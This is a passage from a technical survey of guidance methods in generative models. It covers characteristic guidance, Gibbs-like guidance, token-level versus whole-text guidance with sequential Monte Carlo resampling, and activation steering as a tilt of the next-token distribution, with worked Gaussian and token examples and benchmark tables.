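We can check this against the exact answer. With noise added, the tilted distribution is Gaussian with mean 4.21 and variance 0.619, so the correct noise prediction at $x=0$ is $0.707\times(0-4.21)/0.619=-4.81$. The conditional model at $x_1$ and the unconditional model at $x_2$ also give the same best guess at the clean value, 4.81.

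The gap widens quickly at higher scales. At $\omega=29$, plain guidance would give a clean value of 75, while the exact answer is 5.95. The exact answer does not exceed 6.25 at any scale.

The shift also changes where the sampler evaluates the conditional model. The point $x=0$ lies 3.5 standard deviations from the centre of the noisy conditional data, but $x_1$ lies only 0.3 away. A trained network would be much more reliable at $x_1$, which matters because strong guidance can turn small score errors into large ones, as Chidambaram and colleagues showed. The point where the sampler evaluates the unconditional model moves from the centre of that model's data to 2.4 standard deviations out, which is still within the ordinary range.

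### Finding the shift

The shift $\Delta x$ appears on both sides of its own equation, so a program has to find it by fixed-point iteration. It starts with zero, puts the current value into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next value. In the Gaussian example, the values diverge (1.77, −0.29, 2.11, −0.70) because each round multiplies the error by −1.167. Zheng and Lan's simplest algorithm moves only part of the way toward the new value each time. With half-steps, the values are 0.884, 0.810 and 0.816, the third of which is correct to three digits.

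But the iteration becomes less stable as the guidance scale rises. In this example each full step multiplies the error by $(1-2\omega)/6$, so full steps diverge once $\omega$ exceeds 3.5. At $\omega=29$ the multiplier is −9.5, half-steps diverge too, and only steps smaller than about a fifth of a full step converge. Because the correction is hardest to compute at the high scales where it matters most, Zheng and Lan used two faster methods. RMSprop adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. Anderson acceleration extrapolates from earlier rounds, and was faster than RMSprop on latent diffusion models.

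Each round runs the network again for both predictions. Zheng and Lan allowed at most 10 rounds per denoising step, so in the worst case an image takes roughly ten times the usual computation. The project page for *Characteristic Guidance* offers an extension for Stable Diffusion users, and an example there allows 30 rounds. The iteration often stops before reaching the limit, and Zheng and Lan found that most of the rounds fall in the middle of sampling.

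To speed up convergence, they also kept only a small part of the shift. For pixel models, they replaced $\Delta x$ with its average over each colour channel, so three numbers describe the shift for a whole image. For latent models, they kept only the component along the difference between the two unshifted predictions, again one number per channel. The theorem covers neither simplification. In the pixel version, the correction can only brighten, darken or tint the network's input. This may be enough to fix a washed-out background, but it is much more limited than the full shift in the derivation. All the results on photographs come from these simplified versions.

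### Tests with a known answer

Zheng and Lan first tested the full shift on two-dimensional Gaussians, where the tilted distribution has an exact formula. They used one random sampler and three deterministic ones. With plain guidance, the deterministic samplers produced strongly biased samples with almost no variety. The correction brought all four samplers closer to the target than plain guidance got with its best sampler, the random one. Since the harmonic assumption is exact for Gaussians, this test mainly confirms that the algebra and the iteration work.

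They then trained networks on three Gaussian clusters at the corners of a triangle, two standard deviations apart. The corrected samples were again less biased and more varied. But the boundaries between clusters became less clear where they overlap, and small artefacts appeared because the trained network's errors carried into the iteration.

Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, provides the mathematics for understanding why the boundaries suffer. Up to a rescaling, the score equation is the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which the Laplacian plays the part of viscosity. For two equal Gaussian clusters at $-a$ and $+a$, each with variance $v$ once noise is included, the score is

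$$s(x)=-\frac{x}{v}+\frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{a\,x}{v}\Big).$$

Far from the midpoint the tanh is flat, so the score is nearly linear and the harmonic assumption holds. Near the midpoint the score bends from one line to the other within a layer about $v/a$ wide, where its second derivative is large. As sampling removes noise, $v$ shrinks and the layer becomes sharper. Viscosity keeps the layer smooth. Without viscosity, characteristic curves from the two clusters can cross, which gives a single noisy point two conflicting scores.

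A sampler passes near such layers while it is settling on one cluster. Jin and colleagues placed this in the middle of sampling, which is also when Zheng and Lan's iteration corrects the most. If the two stages coincide, the method's central assumption may be weakest during those corrections.

In Zheng and Lan's third test, the assumption fails outright. They simulated a thin magnet as an 8-by-8 grid of magnetisation values. The energy contains fourth powers of these values, so the score is cubic and its Laplacian is nonzero. The logarithm of the probability is linear in temperature (up to a constant), so tilting produces a colder magnet. Guidance that extrapolates from 201 degrees to 200 and beyond should, at $\omega=4$, produce samples at 196. Other simulation methods can sample the magnet at 196 directly, which provides a reference that is unavailable for photographs.

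Below 200 degrees, the magnet's Curie temperature, the material magnetises in one of two directions, so a histogram of average magnetisation should have two separate peaks. Zheng and Lan trained on 60,000 samples at each of the two temperatures. At lower temperatures, characteristic guidance produced distinct peaks, though slightly out of place, while plain guidance did not. This is good evidence that the method can work even when its assumption is violated. However, the test favoured the method, because the simplified shift kept only the average over the grid and the histograms show average magnetisation.

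### Tests on photographs

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, characteristic guidance lowered FID at every scale with the deterministic sampler DDIM and left the Inception score almost unchanged:

| $\omega$ | FID, plain | FID, corrected | Inception score, plain | Inception score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.52 | 4.46 | 9.18 | 9.23 |
| 1 | 6.22 | 5.86 | 9.52 | 9.53 |
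| 2 | 11.02 | 10.10 | 9.49 | 9.51 |
| 4 | 19.85 | 18.15 | 9.23 | 9.22 |
| 6 | 27.04 | 24.77 | 8.85 | 8.86 |

At $\omega=6$, the correction improved FID by about 8 percent. Switching to a faster deterministic solver helped more, bringing FID to 23.47 with plain guidance, and the correction lowered it further to 21.46.

Zheng and Lan interpret these results as a better balance between control and variety, since the Inception score did not fall, but at high scales the correction does no better on FID and Inception score than slightly weaker guidance. Interpolating between the rows for $\omega=4$ and $\omega=6$, plain guidance at about 5.4 would reach the same FID of 24.8, with a slightly higher Inception score of about 9.0.

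FID is also a poor measure of this method, as Zheng and Lan acknowledge, because the method's tilted target distribution moves away from ordinary images as $\omega$ rises. Even a perfect sampler would have a worse FID at high $\omega$, and no one knows what that FID should be.

On ImageNet, with a latent diffusion model, the correction raised the Inception score but worsened FID. When Zheng and Lan plotted one score against the other, the corrected and plain curves nearly coincided, but each corrected point lay further along, so at a given $\omega$ characteristic guidance behaved like plain guidance at a higher scale. They call this stronger control, and suspect that the result differs from CIFAR-10 because they simplified the shift differently. On both datasets, the scores look much like those of plain guidance at a different scale.

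The pictures give a more favourable impression. Strong plain guidance put CIFAR-10 aircraft against dull or white backgrounds, while the corrected versions had skies with clouds. With the correction, volcanoes from the ImageNet model kept their colour and exposure and had clearer smoke and lava. On Stable Diffusion XL, the correction repaired some anatomy at $\omega=9$ and reduced colour casts at $\omega=29$. Zheng and Lan judged these images by eye, on prompts they chose themselves.

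*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows how easily a change of scale can be mistaken for an improvement. It measures a method's effective scale by projecting the method's update onto the ordinary guidance direction, then compares the method with ordinary guidance at that scale. All eight methods tested this way lost much of their apparent advantage. One was a decoy that the researchers built to score well on automatic measures of human preference without improving the images. Strong guidance scores well on these measures even when it visibly damages the image, while the correction by Sadat and colleagues, which reduces saturation, scored below even ordinary guidance. Characteristic guidance was not among the eight, and its ImageNet curve makes such a test especially desirable.

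*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (2026) reports that restricting guidance to part of the sampling process sometimes improves FID only because it weakens guidance overall.

### Later corrections and a rival explanation

Later methods keep parts of this approach but drop the harmonic assumption. *Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (2025) also solves a fixed-point problem but seeks a different solution. It denoises the current image over a time interval with the caption, reverses that interval without the caption, and repeats. At the fixed point, denoising with or without the caption takes the same noisy image to the same less noisy one. This method moves the sample itself, whereas characteristic guidance shifts only the points where it evaluates the models.

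*CFG-Ctrl* (2026) borrows from control engineering. It treats the difference between the two predictions as an error signal and adds a nonlinear switching term that drives the signal toward a stable path. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Qwen-Image, this method followed prompts better than plain guidance and remained reliable over a wider range of guidance scales. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) instead controls the gap between the model's two estimates of the clean image.

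Another approach corrects the probabilities and leaves the guided score unchanged. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) runs many samples in parallel, gives each a weight, and copies or discards samples according to the weights. This can create and remove probability, which moving a single sample cannot do. The method requires a population of samples but not the harmonic assumption. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) allows the samples to follow other paths, provided the program tracks each sample's density under every model involved.

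All the exact corrections assume that the tilted distribution is the right target. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It finds that, at the scales people use, guidance makes the prediction of the average clean image worse but the samples better. Its explanation is that averages vary less than real images, and guidance restores the lost variance. A rule that chooses the scale by matching variances recovered, without tuning, the hand-picked settings of eleven widely used models for images, video, audio and other data. If this explanation is right, sampling more faithfully from the tilted distribution might not produce pictures people prefer, and the mixing error might be part of why they like guidance.

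### What the derivation requires

To carry characteristic guidance over to another kind of model, one would need:

- a family of densities, from clean data to noise, that both models share and that obeys one Fokker–Planck equation;
- two scores, which a program can evaluate at any noise level and at shifted points as well as the current one;
- a clean end of the process where the linear combination of scores is known to be correct;
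- a Laplacian small enough to ignore, and an iteration that converges.

No one seems to have tried characteristic guidance on a language model. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) cites the method and studies guidance in language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, but the derivation does not apply directly to these models. Tokens are discrete, so one cannot shift them by a small $\Delta x$ or take a gradient with respect to them. The closest work is *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the weighted-sample approach to masked models and uses it to improve code generation.

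In ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, guidance combines logits, as *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. These models have no noise level, so the combination can't be carried back to a noise-free end. Activations are continuous, but ordinary steering has no noise levels or scores either. Using the correction there would first require training a diffusion model on activations, as Luo and colleagues did to repair steered activations.

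Even then, removing the mixing error might not prevent the damage. Suppose that activations on safe and malicious prompts follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Tilting the safe distribution away from the malicious one moves its mean to $\mu_+ + \omega(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ without changing its covariance. Adding the difference-of-means vector, scaled by $\alpha=1+\omega$, to malicious activations produces the same distribution. Ordinary steering would then have no mixing error at any strength, but strong steering would still move activations far from those the model normally produces.

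In image guidance, the pictures that match a caption are a subset of all pictures, so the tilted distribution only changes how often each picture appears. Two opposed sets of prompts don't have this subset relationship, so the tilted distribution itself can lie off-manifold. In that case, even a sampler that reproduced it perfectly would take the model off-manifold.

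## The term missing from guided sampling, in images and in text

Characteristic guidance corrects the guided score under an assumption that holds exactly only for Gaussian data. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact difference between the guided score and the correct one for almost any data. This difference is the gradient of a Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Guidance in language models leaves out a factor of the same form at every token. A program can restore this factor approximately by generating many texts at once and copying some of them.

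### An exact formula for the error

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image $z$. Let $P_z$ be the distribution of those clean images given the caption, and $Q_z$ their distribution without it. The Rényi divergence of order $1+\omega$ between them is

$$R(z)=\frac{1}{\omega}\log\int P_z(x)^{1+\omega}\,Q_z(x)^{-\omega}\,dx.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as $\omega$ goes to zero. At large $\omega$, it depends mostly on the clean images whose probability the caption raises by the largest factor.

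The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid c)\,\mathcal N(z;x,\sigma^2I)=p_\sigma(z\mid c)\,P_z(x),\qquad p(x)\,\mathcal N(z;x,\sigma^2I)=p_\sigma(z)\,Q_z(x).$$

Raise the first equation to the power $1+\omega$ and the second to the power $-\omega$, then multiply them. The powers of the noise density add up to 1, so the left side becomes the tilted density times one copy of the noise. Integrating over $x$ gives

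$$\int p(x\mid c)^{1+\omega}p(x)^{-\omega}\,\mathcal N(z;x,\sigma^2I)\,dx = p_\sigma(z\mid c)^{1+\omega}\,p_\sigma(z)^{-\omega}\;e^{\omega R(z)}.$$

On the left is the density of tilted images with noise added, up to a constant. On the right is the density that guidance uses, multiplied by a correction. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\text{correct score}=\text{guided score}+\omega\,\nabla R(z).$$

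The extra term points toward noisy images for which the clean image still depends strongly on the caption. Moufad and colleagues call it a repulsive force, because in a one-dimensional test guided samples collapsed onto a single mode without it. But a program can't simply add the term, because computing $R$ requires the full distributions $P_z$ and $Q_z$, and a denoising network provides only their averages.

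### A Gaussian example

Suppose clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the caption is a measurement of the clean value with error variance 1. In this example, the measurement equals 0. Given the caption, the clean value has variance 0.5. With $\omega=3$, the conditional score has a total weight of 4, so the tilted distribution has an inverse variance of $4/0.5-3/1=5$, or a variance of 0.2.

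Now add noise of variance 1. The tilted values should have variance $0.2+1=1.2$. Guidance combines the noisy distributions instead, whose variances are 1.5 and 2, and gets an inverse variance of

$$\frac{4}{1.5}-\frac{3}{2}=1.167,$$

which is a variance of 0.857. This is smaller than the variance of the noise alone, so adding noise to clean values could never produce it, whatever their distribution. The guided score is $-1.167z$, the correct score is $-0.833z$, and the missing term is $+0.333z$, which pushes outward.

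Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out what guided sampling finally draws in this example, apart from a change of scale. All the results are Gaussians centred at zero, with these variances:

| $\omega$ | Tilted distribution | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.063 |
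| 9 | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

The variance falls like $1/\omega$ for the random sampler but like $2^{-\omega}$ for the deterministic one. At high scales, the paper's formulas give the random sampler about half the target's variance, although its text says "about twice". The scores here are exact, so the loss of variety comes entirely from the missing term.

Moufad and colleagues also found that evaluating the conditional score at a lower noise level than the unconditional score changes the missing term. In the Gaussian example, replacing the noise variance of 1 with 2.5 for the conditional score and 5 for the unconditional score gives a combined score of $4\times(-z/3)-3\times(-z/6)=-0.833z$, which is exactly right. The best pair of levels depends on the data, but is unknown for real images.

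### Guidance as denoising with a correction

The random sampler does better because part of each of its steps works as a correction. Over a short interval $h$, it moves by $h$ times the guided score and adds noise. The deterministic sampler without guidance moves by $h/2$ times the conditional score. Subtracting the second movement from the first leaves

$$\frac h2\Big[s(z\mid c)+2\omega\,\big(s(z\mid c)-s(z)\big)\Big],$$

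plus the noise. This is one step of Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that repeatedly moves along a score and adds noise until the samples follow the distribution with that score. Bradley and Nakkiran therefore read guidance as a predictor-corrector method. The predictor is an ordinary denoising step without guidance, and the corrector is a Langevin step toward the noisy distribution tilted at $2\omega$, twice the nominal scale.

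One Langevin step at each noise level isn't enough to reach that distribution. When Bradley and Nakkiran took more steps on Stable Diffusion XL, image quality tended to improve, and sometimes the images were good even without guidance. The extra steps also effectively strengthened the guidance, so they did more than improve accuracy. These examples were mainly a check on the theory. The equivalence does not cover the deterministic sampler, which is more common in practice.

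Their paper also gives an example in which guidance makes an imperfect network more reliable. They trained a small network on one-dimensional data in which one class had twelve clusters, with nearly half the points in a single cluster. The network learned the score well near that big cluster and badly elsewhere. Without guidance, its samples differed from those of the exact score. At $\omega=2$, both sets of samples gathered around the big cluster and nearly matched. In Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem, strong guidance pushes samples to where the network is wrong, so whether guidance amplifies or avoids errors seems to depend on where the errors are.

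### Adding a little noise and denoising again

Moufad and colleagues avoid the missing term by using strong guidance only where the term is small. They proved that the term shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2$ as the noise goes to zero. In the Gaussian example, the guided score is 40 percent too steep at $\sigma=1$ and 2 percent at $\sigma=0.1$.

Their algorithm first generates a complete image with weak or no guidance, which preserves variety. It then adds noise up to a modest level $\sigma_*$, removes it with strong guidance, and repeats both steps for a fixed number of rounds. If the denoising used the correct score, each round would turn one sample from the tilted distribution into another, so repeated rounds would settle on that distribution. The name Gibbs-like guidance refers to Gibbs sampling, a classical method that alternates between redrawing one variable and another.

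The choice of $\sigma_*$ is a compromise. In the Gaussian example at $\omega=3$, the variance starts at the conditional value of 0.5. Two rounds with $\sigma_*=0.1$ lower it only to 0.47, because so little noise barely changes the sample. With $\sigma_*=1$ it falls to 0.11, well below the target of 0.2, and with $\sigma_*=0.5$ it reaches 0.21.

On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, Moufad and colleagues compared the method with plain guidance and with limited-interval guidance, which applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels. All three used 32 sampling steps in total, with settings tuned for FID. The DINOv2 distance is computed like FID but uses features from a newer network, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the samples cover.

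| Model and method | FID | DINOv2 distance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, plain guidance | 2.30 | 88.7 | 0.57 |
| Small model, limited interval | 1.71 | 80.8 | 0.61 |
| Small model, Gibbs-like | 1.78 | 75.4 | 0.59 |
| Largest model, plain guidance | 1.81 | 56.8 | 0.65 |
| Largest model, limited interval | 1.50 | 40.1 | 0.68 |
| Largest model, Gibbs-like | 1.48 | 42.9 | 0.68 |

Gibbs-like guidance clearly beats plain guidance, but it only matches the much simpler on-off rule. Both methods avoid guidance at high noise, which probably accounts for most of the gain. The best settings were also mild, with $\omega$ between 1 and 1.3, so the table doesn't show how well the method works at scales that oversaturate colours. A third round made the results worse because a fixed budget then leaves fewer steps for each round.

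A test on sound used stronger guidance. On 1,000 AudioCaps captions, plain guidance at $\omega=3.5$ had a Fréchet Audio Distance (a version of FID for sound) of 1.78, and limited-interval guidance at $\omega=4$ had 1.74. One round of Gibbs-like guidance at $\omega=4$, after starting at $\omega=0.5$, lowered the distance to 1.61.

### Guidance on next-token scores

Guidance is easier to set up for a language model than for an image generator, because removing the prompt from the input turns the same network into the unconditional model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, ran models with and without the prompt and, at each step, added $\omega$ times the difference in logits to the prompted model's logits. (They count from one, so their scale of 1.5 is $\omega=0.5$.)

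Mild guidance helped on many tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent at $\omega=0.5$. On longer outputs, performance began to decline at lower guidance strengths. A small code-writing model solved 11.0 percent of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8 percent at $\omega=0.1$ and 8.6 percent at $\omega=1$. With 100 attempts per problem, its success rate fell from 22.0 to 17.6 percent, so guidance also removed some rare correct solutions. On school arithmetic problems, strong guidance still produced answers in the right format, but fewer of them were correct.

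Stronger guidance worked for chat style. Sanchez and colleagues guided a chatbot from its default instructions toward edited ones, such as a request for a sad response, and collected 611 votes from 71 people. At $\omega=2$, voters judged the guided answer better at following the instructions 75 percent of the time, and it was no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at $\omega=3$.

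Improbable tokens explain part of the trouble at high scales. For example, an ordinary token might have a probability of 0.5 with or without the prompt, while a strange one has a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and 0.00001 without it. At $\omega=1$ the strange token is a fifth as likely as the ordinary one. At $\omega=2$ its weight is $0.001^3/0.00001^2=10$, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary token, so it is twenty times as likely. A network's estimate of 0.00001 is also unreliable. If the true value were 0.00002, the training loss would hardly change, but the guided weight at $\omega=2$ would be a quarter as large. Similarly, in image models, errors too rare to affect training matter once guidance pushes samples to where they occur.

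*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) handles such tokens by excluding any to which the prompted model assigns too low a probability. The rule has no justification in terms of a tilted distribution, but it worked well in practice.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* uses a similar safeguard for steering through logits. It uses token counts to identify which tokens are typical of, say, polite or easily readable text. At each step, it adds a constant to the logits of the most typical tokens among the model's most probable candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in hitting a target reading level peaked at a constant of 1.5, which multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted one by about 4.5, and declined at higher values.

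At its best setting, the method reached the target reading level 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 percent for prompting, as judged by GPT-4o. Perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable, improved from 12.0 to 8.9. On politeness, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 77.2 percent, but perplexity worsened from 18.6 to 25.9. The runs also used a penalty on repeated three-token sequences, which may have masked looping in the text.

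Guidance has remained uncommon in language models, as *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* notes.

### Guiding each token and guiding the whole text

For a single token, adding logits gives the tilted distribution exactly. For a whole text $y$, the product of the guided token probabilities is not proportional to $p(y\mid c)^{1+\omega}p(y)^{-\omega}$, because at each step softmax divides by a number that depends on the text so far. Sanchez and colleagues extended the single-token result to whole texts by writing that the two are proportional. The comparison with images below is derived from the definitions, and the closest published theorem covers a special case.

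At step $t$, softmax divides by

$$Z_t=\sum_v p(v\mid y_{<t},c)^{1+\omega}\,p(v\mid y_{<t})^{-\omega}=e^{\omega R_t},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $R_t$ is the Rényi divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the prompt. Token-level guidance therefore draws a whole text with probability

$$p(y\mid c)^{1+\omega}\,p(y)^{-\omega}\,\exp\!\Big(-\omega\sum_t R_t\Big).$$

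It penalises texts that pass through points where the prompt makes a difference. Jiang and Ma's formula for guided images has the same structure and integrates the disagreement between the two scores along the sampler's path.

To sample from the tilted distribution over whole texts, a program would have to multiply each candidate token's guided weight by

$$\sum_{u}p(u\mid y_{<t},v,c)^{1+\omega}\,p(u\mid y_{<t},v)^{-\omega}=e^{\omega R(v)},$$

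where $u$ runs over every possible continuation after token $v$. This is the factor $e^{\omega R(z)}$ from the image case, with an unfinished text in place of the noisy image and its possible continuations in place of the clean images.

A two-token example shows the effect at $\omega=1$. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both models. After A, the prompted model gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the unprompted model gives them 0.5 each. After B, both models give 0.5 each. Token-level guidance sees no difference between A and B and picks A half the time. But the factor for A is

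$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.5}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.5}=1.64,$$

and the factor for B is 1. Guidance on the whole text therefore picks A with probability $1.64/2.64$, or 62 percent. At $\omega=4$ the factor is 9.4 and the probability 90 percent, while token-level guidance still picks A half the time.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, proved the special case with only one model, whose probabilities are raised to a power greater than 1. This is equivalent to guiding away from a model that assigns every text the same probability. Raising the probability of each token gives different odds between two candidate tokens than raising the probability of the whole text. The odds differ by a factor that depends on the Rényi entropies of the tokens' continuations, and whole-text sampling favours tokens whose continuations are more predictable. In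 the two-token example the unprompted model is uniform, so squaring the prompted model's probabilities gives the same 62 percent. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adds that the two methods agree on the last token, where no continuation remains.

The gap can be large in practice. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find physicists who were also authors. Multiplying token by token put too much weight on generic completions such as "a great guy", and too little on "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both a physicist and an author. These scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-text product, but only 0.09 with the token-by-token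 product. Unlike guidance, this method gives both prompts positive powers, but the gap again comes from normalising at every step.

It is less clear that the missing factor explains why strong guidance ruins text. In a loop, the repeated phrase is the obvious continuation with or without the prompt, so the divergence at each step is close to zero, and so is the penalty. Compared with the tilted distribution, token-level guidance therefore gives loops more weight relative to text that the prompt keeps influencing, which might contribute to repetition. But restoring the factor doesn't always increase variety. It spreads the samples out in the Gaussian example, but in the two-token example it changes an even split to 62 percent for one token.

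### Resampling and its cost

The factor depends on everything that could follow, so no adjustment based on the next token alone can restore it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. The same problem arises in models that denoise all the tokens of a text together, where *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) compromises by tilting each token separately.

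Sequential Monte Carlo, the weighted-sample approach that Feynman-Kac correctors use for images, offers an approximation. For language models, each sample, or particle, is a text. If a program chooses tokens with ordinary token-level guidance, it multiplies each particle's weight at every step by $Z_t$, the number softmax divides by, which it can compute from the logits it already has. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights.

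With 100 particles in the two-token example, about 50 start with A and 50 with B. At the second token, the weight of each A particle rises to 1.64, and the weight of each B particle stays at 1. The total weights are 82 and 50, which gives A the correct share of 62 percent.

For images, Moufad and colleagues rederive the weights used in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*. For small steps, the log-weight grows by $\omega(1+\omega)\,\sigma\lVert s(z\mid c)-s(z)\rVert^2$ per unit decrease in the noise level. This is Jiang and Ma's penalty with the opposite sign.

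The weights are exact, but the samples follow the target exactly only with infinitely many particles. The factor for choosing A is also applied one step after the choice. In a long text, it may be applied hundreds of tokens later, after the program has dropped the particles that would have benefited. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, without resampling, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the tokens. Guidance already runs the network twice per token, so 16 particles need 32 runs for every token of the final text.

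Researchers have reduced the computation needed for the one-model case, known as power sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses the same kind of incremental weights. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a Llama model with one billion parameters to propose tokens for one with eight billion, and reports first-attempt accuracy 10 percent higher than ordinary sampling from the larger model. Tomihari and Sato moved the computation into training by training a model on texts from power sampling. The trained model could match or exceed power sampling with much less computation per answer.

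Sampling more faithfully from the target helps only if the target is good. Tomihari and Sato proved that the gain in correct answers depends on how closely correctness correlates with the model's log-probability. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) finds that power sampling can make answers worse, and it analyses the ideal target separately from the error caused by using too few particles.

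Resampling could show how much of the damage from guidance comes from the missing factor. The method of Chan and colleagues works with any rule for combining models, including guidance, as long as the total weight over all texts is finite. A test could repeat the code benchmark at $\omega=1$ with enough particles and check whether first-attempt success recovers from 8.6 percent toward 11.0. No one seems to have done this. If success didn't recover, the tilted distribution itself would be a likely cause, since it also gives extra weight to the strange tokens that strong guidance favours.

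## Adding a steering vector with growing strength

Activation steering began without a target distribution, so researchers first measured its limits experimentally. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a range of strengths that changed a model's answers without noticeably lowering its test scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later derived how each next-token probability changes with the steering strength $\alpha$ in a simplified language model. In that model, steering tilts the next-token distribution in the same form as guidance does.

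### The range from −5 to 5

Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features, most of them related to social bias or politics. It added each feature's direction to the residual stream at nine strengths from −20 to 20, then tested the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was similar on PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research.

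Steering within the usable range preserved general ability and had clear effects, but some of them were unintended. Raising a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percent. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with only 3.9 percent for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. A "gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent.

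The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how steering strength changed a model's response to a request to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender-bias feature at 5, it wrote one completion and added a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it began "Hi there" and discussed the number of men in elementary teaching. This text was still fluent and about gender, but it no longer answered the request.

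Anthropic called its choice of −20 to 20 arbitrary and did not explain why accuracy began to drop near 5. It also sampled only ten answers per question, so it could have missed small drops in accuracy inside the range.

### From a steering vector to a tilt

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used Anthropic's accuracy curve to motivate their theory. They start with a vocabulary divided into separate concepts, such as three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context, such as "aab", contains tokens from only one concept. The next token can belong to any concept, but each token is more probable after a context from its own concept than after a context from another.

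The model stores a separate vector $h$ for each context, which training can set to any value, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the logits $Wh$. It has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that softmax of the logits gives exactly the next-token frequencies in the data. On a small example, ordinary gradient descent nearly achieved this, reaching a loss of 1.3318 when the lowest possible value was 1.3317.

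Let $P$ be a set of contexts from the target concept and $N$ an equally large set of other contexts. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between their average vectors. Because the logits are linear in $h$, steering adds a difference of average logits:

$$W(h+\alpha v)=Wh+\alpha\Big(\operatorname*{avg}_{i\in P}Wh_i-\operatorname*{avg}_{i\in N}Wh_i\Big).$$

With perfect training, each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability, plus a constant that is the same for every token. Softmax ignores such constants. The change in the logit of token $z$ is therefore $\alpha M(z)$, where

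$$M(z)=\operatorname*{avg}_{i\in P}\log p(z\mid c_i)-\operatorname*{avg}_{i\in N}\log p(z\mid c_i).$$

Adding to a logit multiplies a probability, so the steered model draws the next token from

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call $M(z)$ the log-odds of token $z$ between the two sets of texts. If $z$ is typically 2.7 times as probable in the target texts as in the others, $M(z)$ is about 1, and each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the token's weight by 2.7.

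This has the form of the tilted distribution. Write $g_+(z)$ and $g_-(z)$ for the geometric means of the token's probability over $P$ and $N$. Then steering and guidance draw from

$$p(z\mid c)\left(\frac{g_+(z)}{g_-(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(z\mid c)\left(\frac{p(z\mid c)}{p(z)}\right)^{\omega},$$

up to normalisation. The two would coincide if $P$ contained only the current text with its prompt, and $N$ only the same text without it. In practice, steering uses one average ratio for every text.

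The tradeoff that Metzer and colleagues proved for guidance holds here too, with the average $M$ replacing alignment and $\alpha$ replacing $\omega$. In this model, no nonlinear correction could therefore raise the average $M$ at the same divergence from the unsteered distribution, at least for a single token. Over a whole text, steering leaves out the same kind of factor as token-level guidance, because softmax again normalises at every step.

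### Three tokens

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before steering, with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. At $\alpha=1$ their weights are $0.5$, $0.3e=0.815$ and $0.2e^2=1.478$. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.793, gives the third row of the table.

| $\alpha$ | Token with $M=0$ | Token with $M=1$ | Token with $M=2$ | Last two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
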